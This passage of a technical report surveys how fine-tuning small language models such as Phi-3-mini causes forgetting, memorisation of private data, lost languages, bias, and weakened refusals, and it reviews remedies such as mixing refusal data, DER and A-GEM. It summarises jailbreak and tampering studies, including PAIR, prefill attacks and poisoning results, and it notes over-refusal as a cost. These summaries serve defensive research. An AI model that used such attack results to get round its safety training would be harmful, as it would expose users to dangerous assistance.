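Refusal tests are a poor way to find out whether narrow training has caused misbehaviour elsewhere, so the developer should also ask the model ordinary open questions, including some that resemble the training data. Rare misbehaviour takes many answers to detect. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer among 100 independent answers is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 answers, it is about 95%.

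## What other errors can fine-tuning introduce?

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts, repeat private text from its training data, lose the ability to use some languages or answer formats, and pick up prejudices. Some of these faults come from the data, so if the examples contain a customer's phone number or the wrong Wi-Fi settings, the model may repeat them. Other faults appear even when every training example is correct, because training on new material disrupts what the model learned earlier. Checking the data can reveal a phone number or a wrong answer, but it can't show what the model will forget.

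### New facts can damage old ones

A company might fine-tune a model on information about its new products. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on new facts affects a model's accuracy on facts it has already learned. Hallucinations are false statements presented as fact. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as who founded an organisation or where a place is.

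Before training, the researchers collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as well known if the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt, and put it in a second category if that answer was right with only some prompts. A fact was weakly known if the model got it right only when it sampled less probable answers, and unknown if the model never got it right.

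They then trained separate copies of the model on each type of fact. The table shows accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training data. Training stopped either when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, when the model had learned every training example.

| Facts in the training data | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
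| Well known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known with some prompts | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Learning only unknown facts made the model wrong about nearly half of what it had known well, even though all the training answers were correct. The natural mixture of known and unknown facts did much less damage, although the model didn't know 36% of the facts in the source dataset.

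Unknown facts took much longer to learn than known ones, and the harm came as the model learned them. Let $K$ be the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $U$ the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. Accuracy on the whole test set, which also included questions the model could not answer before training, was approximately

$$36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

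percent. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the formula gives 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data, though less steeply.

### Why names that look alike cause trouble

The effect also occurs in models smaller than Phi-3-mini. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The decline therefore came from learning new facts rather than from practice at answering questions.

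The researchers considered three explanations. The model might learn to give an answer whether or not it knows one, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The model learned all the new facts in both cases.

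Fine-tuning on a million invented places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while using random codes as names reduced it by no more than 4. Neither a general tendency to answer nor limited model capacity explains such a large difference. In a test with 10,000 places, the researchers also replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. The more closely the model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities, the more its accuracy fell, with losses of 2.1 to 10.3 points.

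A simplified model of memory shows how this could happen. Suppose the network represents each subject $x$ by a list of numbers $k_x$ and each answer $y$ by a list $u_y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta \, \big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. A random code has little in common with Milan, so it barely changes that score. Real networks are more complicated, and the researchers use the formula only to predict which facts are most at risk.

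This suggests that a company whose new products have names similar to its old ones should test the model on the old products too.

The mix of new and familiar facts in the training data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same size of Qwen model on facts about invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. When all the training facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half after three epochs, and accuracy on real-world questions also fell. Even a few new facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same type. Mixing in familiar ones made the decline much more gradual.

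After such training, the model relied less on the person's name in the question and more on the surrounding words. This could occur alongside the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, since both would make it harder for the model to distinguish one subject from another.

Fine-tuning may fail to teach new facts in a usable form. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), the model reached 80% accuracy on questions similar to the training data but recalled none of the new entities with uncommon names.

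### Private text in the fine-tuning data

A model has memorised a passage if, given the beginning, it reproduces the rest word for word. Training lowers the loss by making each token of a target answer more probable, even if that token is part of someone's address. Suppose a model gives each token of a 20-token passage a probability of 0.9. The chance of sampling the whole passage is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If further epochs raise each probability to 0.99, the chance becomes 82%.

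Fine-tuned models can repeat their training data word for word. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fully fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. On average, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did this for 12.2% of the examples, and Llama-3-8B for 18.0%. Medical phrases, questions and names were among the text most at risk of being memorised.

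Some of these matches may be stock phrases. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the usual minimum length for ruling out coincidence. Length matters less for private data, since revealing a phone number is harmful even though it is short.

In the one direct test on Phi, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) put made-up passwords, access keys and card numbers in training conversations (*Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). Given part of a secret, Phi-3-mini completed it in 5.2% of tests before fine-tuning and in 72.4% after fine-tuning on repeated copies.

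The increase is plausible, but the exact figures mean little because the paper does not report how many secrets were planted, how often they appeared or how long training lasted. Some of the secrets were also easy to guess, including a card number made of four fives, four fours, four threes and four twos. That may explain how the released model could complete secrets it had presumably never been trained on.

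### Names that appear only in the prompts

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models memorise personal data that appears in the prompts but not in the target answers. They used German hospital discharge summaries to train models to write follow-up plans, which did not require patients' names. They then tested each model by giving it the text before a name and the name's first letter.

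| Model | Correct names before | Correct names after | Different names before | Different names after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 | 22 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 41 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 | 44 | 36 |

The number of correct names rose in the four models with up to 3 billion parameters and fell in the three larger ones. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, is between the two groups in size, so these results don't show whether its number would rise or fall.

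The largest increase, from 25 to 91, disappears if each name is counted only once, because the model produced 15 different names both before and after training. The models also got many names right before training on the hospital's data, presumably because those names are common. Fine-tuning seems to make small models more likely to reveal names from prompts, but in this test it exposed few additional people.

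A name's frequency in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it, so removing only the most frequent names would be a poor safeguard.

### Personal data from earlier training

Fine-tuning can also bring back personal data that a model saw in earlier training and seemed to have forgotten. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Janus Interface* that someone could do this deliberately with models including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on a few people's details, the researchers could recover more than ten times as much of other people's data as with their baseline.

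In GPT-2, whose internal states could be examined, most layers had preserved the links between people and their details. Only the last layer had changed much, and a little related training restored it. Guo and colleagues propose something similar for lost refusals.

Fine-tuned models can also leak personal information without anyone intending it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into encyclopedia articles, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They saved copies of the model during training and tested each copy with 25,000 prompts. The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, after it had trained on other text.

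Similar names were the main trigger. The researchers identified 177 such cases, removed later training text that overlapped with the names in the addresses, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. Adding one customer's details to the training data could therefore expose those of another customer with a similar name.

Borkar and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can also expose personal data from pretraining. That is plausible, but this experiment does not test it directly because the addresses came from the fine-tuning data.

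Fine-tuning can also hide earlier data. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), after three epochs of fine-tuning, researchers could no longer extract about 30% of the pretraining code samples they had extracted before.

Estimates of how much memorised text fine-tuning can reveal also depend on how researchers count it. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text but disputes a recent claim that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The test behind that claim counted matches as short as five words, pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, and used prompts that summarised the excerpt and could give away some of its wording.

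### Lost languages and answer formats

Fine-tuning can make a model lose skills that the training examples leave out. For example, Qwen gave single-letter answers after multiple-choice training, and Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on MMLU after training on 100 instructions.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some languages. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on some languages can damage translation in others, and that small models trained on large datasets are the most vulnerable. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B on translations into or out of German or Thai made it worse at translating in several directions. Training on text in just one of those languages left translation largely unchanged. However, only the single-language training included extra text from widely used languages, which may have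 protected the model.

A low score after fine-tuning can come from a testing error rather than a lost skill. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) examined models from three families after fine-tuning on Greek. One model seemed to have become worse because the testing software had added a stray marker to its correct answers, and the judge model had rejected them. Fixing the error turned the apparent loss into a gain. General ability did not change in two of the families, and the third lost 3.2 points in Greek. Some versions did become worse at answering in a required format.

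Fine-tuning can make a model answer in the wrong language, which can also distort its test score. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes a Qwen2 model that answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, after further training, all in English, to make it forget certain information. A test that compared wording would have counted those answers as evidence of forgetting. Llama 2 did not switch languages after the same kind of training.

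### Bias and agreement in the examples

Bias and excessive agreement can come directly from the target answers. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers in a support dataset accept the customer's own explanation of a fault, and the prompts contain nothing that helps the model tell good explanations from bad ones. If the model agrees with probability $p$, its average loss on that choice is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

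which is lowest when $p = q$. If the support staff agreed 90% of the time, training pushes the model towards agreeing 90% of the time, even if customers were right in only half the cases.

A fine-tuned model can behave more extremely than its training data. At temperature 0, a model that has learned to agree with 90% probability will agree every time. This effect can also amplify prejudice. If past decisions favoured one group of applicants 60% of the time, a model that learned this pattern could favour that group in every otherwise equal case.

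Fine-tuning can also increase biased output when the training data have nothing to do with social groups. Domingues and colleagues measured more discrimination after training on insecure code, and Phi-3-mini wrote more toxic text about race after training on the Dolly dataset.

### Why task accuracy can hide the damage

Validation examples usually come from the same source as the training data. If the data contain a bias, these examples probably contain it too, so the validation score rises as the model learns the bias. Forgetting facts or languages doesn't affect the score unless the task needs them. Gekhman and colleagues could detect forgetting with ordinary validation questions because their task was to recall facts, but validation on a set of support conversations would probably not reveal it.

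Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of hidden loss after training the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to ordinary instructions, rose from 38.8% to 50.5% by the fourth epoch. But its accuracy on facts the researchers had set aside fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% at the end, a drop that a developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have missed.

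A model can also score well on its task while memorising training data. The Llama 3.2 1B model that repeated more patients' names also wrote better follow-up plans, and its score rose from 0.52 to 0.71. Slack and Al Moubayed found that memorisation often increased sharply before task performance peaked, so the version with the highest score may still have memorised a lot.

A developer can test for these faults by running the same tests on both the released and the fine-tuned model. One set of questions can cover facts that the released model knew, and another can use the languages that customers speak. The developer can also give the model the beginnings of training examples to see whether it completes them with private text. To test for bias or excessive agreement, the developer can use pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's group or in the opinion the user expresses.

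## Are small models more fragile than large ones?

The evidence does not show that small models are generally more fragile than large ones. Many small models comply with more harmful requests than large ones before any fine-tuning, but differences in training seem to explain this better than size does. Studies of what models lose in fine-tuning have reached different conclusions about whether larger models lose less, and few measured refusals. Losing refusals probably matters more when a model runs on a phone or laptop, where no outside filter checks its answers, but this is mostly an argument rather than a measured result.

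### Do small models start out less safe?

Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, so comparisons within one family are more informative. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and averaged the results into an overall score out of 100. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. The Gemma and Llama families also levelled off at around 4 billion, which is about the size of Phi-3-mini.

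The overall score includes factual accuracy and secure programming, so some of the early rise may reflect general ability. The score for handling harmful prompts hardly varied among the larger Qwen3.5 models: 86.6 at 9 billion parameters, 85.6 at 27 billion and 85.4 at 122 billion. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 99.0 on the same tests, above GPT-5's 95.6. But on jailbreak prompts, Phi-4 scored 56.8 and GPT-5 scored 90.2.

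In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues found no general relationship between size and safety in 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models tended to be less safe. These rankings describe the worst case, because the researchers scored each model by whichever of several attacks worked best, including some that wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it. Without those attacks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was safer than the 8-billion one when reasoning was off (unsafe responses to 7.0% of prompts versus 8.8%), but less safe when the models reasoned before answering (21.9% versus 15.6%).

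Neither study provides much evidence about models below 3 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, first directly and then using 11 jailbreak methods. The next table shows how often models from five families complied with the direct questions.

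| Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 (chat versions) | 1.6B: 75.7% | 12B: 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 35.7%; 1.7B: 24.3% | 4B: 22.9%; 14B: 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 12.9% | 3B: 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B: 21.4% | 3B: 27.1% |
| SmolLM | 135M: 48.6%; 360M: 68.6% | 1.7B: 71.4% |

Larger models were safer in the first two families, about equally safe in the next two (the Llama models differed by four questions) and less safe in the last. Across all 59 models, size barely correlated with the average attack success rate (0.11, not statistically significant). Two of the jailbreak methods worked significantly better on larger models. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the smallest models often fail to understand an elaborate jailbreak prompt and give irrelevant replies.

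Training made a large difference between models of the same size. A 2-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM complied with 18.6% of the direct questions after supervised fine-tuning. A version further trained with DPO, which Microsoft also used for Phi-3, complied with 45.7%. Whether DPO weakens refusals depends on which answers the developer marks as preferred.

The Phi models did well for their size. Phi-3-mini complied with 14.3% or 17.1% of the direct questions, depending on the version, and Phi-3.5-mini with 20.0%. The two larger models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, complied with 18.6% and 20.0%. Phi-3-mini was about as vulnerable as the larger models to PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Within the Phi-3 family, safety did not rise steadily with size, since Phi-3-small refused more of the unsafe XSTest prompts than either the smaller or the larger model.

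Small models do have a poor record as a group. In the tests by Wang, He and colleagues, 22 of the 59 models complied with more than half of the direct questions. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) found most small models more susceptible to jailbreaks than large ones. It lists likely causes including inadequate safety training and methods for making models cheaper, such as compression and training on a larger model's outputs. A developer choosing an unfamiliar small model therefore has good reason to test it, but a larger version would not necessarily be safer.

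### Do small models forget more during fine-tuning?

The most direct early test of size and forgetting is by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They took four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, and trained each on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task they tested the model's general abilities. If $R_0$ is the accuracy before training and $R_m$ the accuracy after task $m$, their forgetting score for a test is

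$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{R_0-R_m}{R_0},$$

the average share of the original accuracy that the model had lost. These are the results for MMLU:

| BLOOMZ model | Before | After five tasks | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

By this measure the larger models forgot more, but all four ended close to the 25% expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the largest model lost the most because it started with the highest score.

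The ranking reverses if forgetting is defined as losing accuracy above the level of guessing, so the same experiment can support either conclusion. The 7.1-billion-parameter model started 8.1 points above the 25% expected from guessing and ended 0.6 points above it. It kept about 8% of its advantage, while the other three models kept none of theirs. On RACE, a reading test where guessing also gives 25%, the largest model kept 34% of its advantage and the smallest kept 19%.

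Later papers cite this research group for opposite claims. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) correctly reports the study's finding that forgetting grows with model size. *RL's Razor* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues for the claim that forgetting shrinks as models grow. That may be a different paper, because the group wrote at least three on forgetting in 2023.

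Newer experiments have not settled the matter:

- *RL's Razor* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger ones started out with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning the task and keeping those abilities was the same at all three sizes.
- *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting its pretraining text. Smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones kept more.
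- In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters kept its other languages much better than one with 0.5 billion.
- *CapTrack* (2026) covers many abilities and finds no consistent relationship with size. The clearest exception was the handling of citations, where small models got worse by more.

Small models seem more likely to forget than large ones when the training is heavy or the model is very small. This fits the idea that they have less room to store new material alongside the old. However, none of these four results concerns refusals, which can weaken separately.

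### Do larger models return to their old behaviour faster?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that safety training is easy to undo because it uses so little data compared with pretraining. They treat a language model as a compressor that has to fit several datasets at once. If a little further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens by an amount $\Delta_i$ that is roughly inversely proportional to the dataset's size $|D_i|$:

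$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{safety}}|\,\Delta_{\text{safety}}.$$

If the safety data were a ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining data, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen ten thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about how text is distributed, and model size does not appear in the result.

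Ji and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of its replies along the way. The larger the model, the faster its safety fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. The same pattern appeared when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. They interpret the rapid fall as a return to the behaviour learned in pretraining.

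This suggests that a larger model can lose its safety training more readily. But the second round of training used answers that were the opposite of the first, so the result is weak evidence about harmless data such as customer-support dialogues. The researchers also did the safety training themselves, with far fewer examples than a company like Microsoft would probably use.

Other experiments with harmful data also give little reason to think that size protects a model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compares several sizes from each model family after five epochs of training on partly harmful data. Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour on average, although Gemma-2 probably showed the reverse. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on ten harmful examples severely reduced the safety of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, as it did with smaller models. Emergent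 misalignment was also generally more severe in larger models. One plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, good or bad.

The amount of pretraining may matter as well as model size. When Ji and colleagues repeated their experiment with copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the copies with more pretraining lost their safety faster at first. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on about 870 tokens per parameter and Phi-3-medium on about 340. If these findings carry over to Phi, Phi-3-mini may be harder to fine-tune without side effects, but nobody seems to have compared the two models.

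### What happens to refusals after harmless training?

The most relevant experiment would be to fine-tune several sizes of one model family, all with the same safety training, on the same harmless data and then measure refusals. No published study seems to have done this over a wide range of sizes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* comes closest, with two Llama and two Qwen models. Only the smallest, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, became more harmful on average, and the two safety measures used often gave conflicting results for that model.

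Comparisons between families are hard to interpret. After training on Dolly, for example, toxicity rose about as much in Phi-3-mini as in Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large. All the models Cao and colleagues trained had at least 8 billion parameters, and the only one whose refusals clearly weakened after training on mathematics had 13 billion. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones would lose their refusals as easily.

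Larger size therefore doesn't reliably keep fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals, at least up to the sizes researchers have tested. Researchers don't yet know whether fine-tuning typically weakens refusals more in a model with 4 billion parameters than in one with 14 or 70 billion.

### What changes on a phone or laptop?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before the user sees it. It can also keep records, suspend users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help, and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. A model that runs offline on a user's device may have none of these protections, so its own refusals may be the only safeguard.

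The same loss of safety can do more harm when no filter checks the model's answers. In a made-up example, fine-tuning raises a model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 20%. If a filter on the server catches 90% of the harmful answers, the share of harmful requests that succeed rises from 0.2% to 2%. Without the filter, it rises from 2% to 20%.

Filters can run on a device, but they use memory that the model also needs. The classifier that Wang, He and colleagues used to judge answers has 13 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Phi-3-mini. Li, Zhen and colleagues used one with 8 billion, which would need about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, more than twice as much as Phi-3-mini. Smaller filters exist, though they may miss more. Wang, He and colleagues argue that small models on devices therefore tend to lack strong filters, and that misuse is harder to trace when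 no requests pass through a company's servers. Both points are plausible, but their experiments did not measure how often apps on real devices lack filters or how much misuse goes unnoticed.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts about 2,700 models derived from four popular small ones with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers tested only 14 variants, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so the study does not show what share of the 2,700 is unsafe. It also gives no matching count for large models, which developers fine-tune and share as well.

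However, a small model that complies with a harmful request may be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. In the tests by Wang, He and colleagues, many of the least safe small models gave repetitive answers with little practical detail. Dolly-v2-3b, for example, had a repetition rate of about 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models. These results are less reassuring for Phi-3-mini, which is much more capable than most models of its size.

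The extra risk on devices comes more from where the model runs than from its size. Anyone with enough hardware can run a large open model without a filter, and a company can put a filter in front of a small model on its servers. Companies also keep control of some models on devices. Microsoft can replace the small model inside Windows through an update, but it cannot recall the copies of Phi-3 that people have downloaded and fine-tuned.

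## What prevents or repairs the damage?

Developers can limit the damage by checking the data before training, changing how the model trains, or repairing the model afterwards. Adding some safety data to the training mix is one of the easiest remedies and has some of the best results. But nearly all the evidence comes from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. For Phi-3, gentler training settings seem to be the only remedy with published results.

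### Screening the training data

Screening works best for faults that are visible in the text, such as phone numbers, wrong answers and openly harmful requests, but even then the results depend on the tool. In the 2023 experiments with Alpaca and Dolly, the researchers also ran three existing moderation tools on 100 openly harmful training examples. The tools flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, using written criteria, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score.

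Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes extra checks that the company runs on the training data and outputs of models its customers fine-tune from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Developers who train Phi on their own hardware have to run such checks themselves.

A content filter can't detect harmless examples that weaken refusals, because nothing in their text is harmful. Ranking examples by risk works better, but the riskiest examples may be the ones the developer needs. For example, numbered lists seem risky, but removing them from a support dataset would remove most of its troubleshooting instructions. Rewriting examples can preserve their content, as it did with the cybersecurity data.

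### Released models that resist further training

The company that publishes a model can try to make its refusals more durable, for instance by simulating later fine-tuning during safety training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 21 open models, five of which had such protection. None was a Phi model. The tests covered both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. For each test, the researchers tried many training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

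All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one test. Results were slightly better for accidental damage. Harmless fine-tuning gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average harmfulness score of 0.35, and a protection method called CRL reduced this to 0.26. Both figures are for the worst settings the researchers found, so ordinary fine-tuning would usually do less damage. Another method, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected one.

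Few developers would accept that loss to guard against an accident. They control the training, so they can protect the model's refusals during fine-tuning with a smaller loss.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simplest change to training is to add harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss then rises if the model becomes less likely to refuse them, which gives the fine-tuning objective the safety term it otherwise lacks. The 2023 experiments included a test of this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca:

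| Refusal examples added | Answers with the most harmful score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The first 250 examples helped, but adding more made no clear difference, given a margin of error of about 6 points on 330 test requests. Even the best result was well above the released model's 5.5%.

Adding too few refusals may have almost no effect. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) also added safety examples to Alpaca, but the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell only from 86.7% to 80.0%. They attribute the weak result to the size of the dataset and report adding only ten safety examples to about 50,000 ordinary ones.

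### Continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on a series of tasks without making it forget the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied its methods to fine-tuning by treating safety as the earlier task. They first safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked dangerous. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on mathematics problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or programming tasks.

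The table shows the results with harmless data. Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on the task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
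| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, which works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, collect a small set of harmful requests with refusals. The researchers used 5% as many as there were task examples, so 250 for mathematics.
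2. Run the safety-trained model on them and store its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token.
3. During fine-tuning, compute the ordinary loss on the task examples.
4. Run the current model on some of the stored requests and measure how far its logits have moved from the stored ones.
5. Add that distance to the loss and update the weights.

If $z$ stands for the stored logits and $f_\theta(x)$ for the current ones on request $x$, training minimises

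$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Ordinary refusal examples only reward the model for giving one particular refusal. DER also preserves how strongly the model preferred that refusal to every alternative.

Storing the logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would take about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, because Phi-3.5-mini has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. With LoRA, the software can instead recompute the logits when needed by switching off the added matrices and running the original model.

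For harmless data, A-GEM did about as well. It compares the task gradient $g$ with the gradient $g_s$ of the loss on stored refusals. If $g \cdot g_s$ is negative, a step that helps the task would make the refusals less likely, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s.$$

The main evidence for choosing DER over A-GEM comes from tests with contaminated training data. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 2.3% with DER and 16.6% with A-GEM.

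EWC's weak result on mathematics is also relevant to where safety is encoded in a model. EWC uses Fisher information to estimate how much each weight matters for safety, then penalises changes to the important ones. But it considers each weight separately, so it can miss small changes that are harmful in combination.

### How much continual learning costs

The loss of task performance looks small. DER reduced mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 500 problems. Over-refusal is a larger problem. In the experiments with 10% harmful data, DER models refused 14.4% of harmless but dangerous-looking requests after mathematics training and 16.1% after programming training. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so some of these refusals may come from its original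 safety training. Over-refusal matters more for Phi-3-mini, which already refused too many harmless requests.

After mathematics training with LwF, the model refused only 3.0% of such requests. LwF needs no safety examples because it penalises changes in the model's internal states on the developer's own prompts. But when 20% of the training data was harmful, 55.6% of attacks succeeded. LwF therefore suits developers who are confident that their data is safe.

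The table omits simple mixing, which was also effective. Alssum and colleagues tested it only with 10% harmful data, where it reduced the attack success rate from an average of 81% across the three tasks to about 6%. DER reduced it to about 3%, so most of the benefit came from including safety examples in training at all. A small number may be enough, since the attack success rate with DER after mathematics training was 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250.

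These results may not carry over fully to Phi. The researchers did the model's safety training themselves, and the safety data they reused came from the same collection. Developers working with Phi don't have Microsoft's safety data and would have to use a public collection instead.

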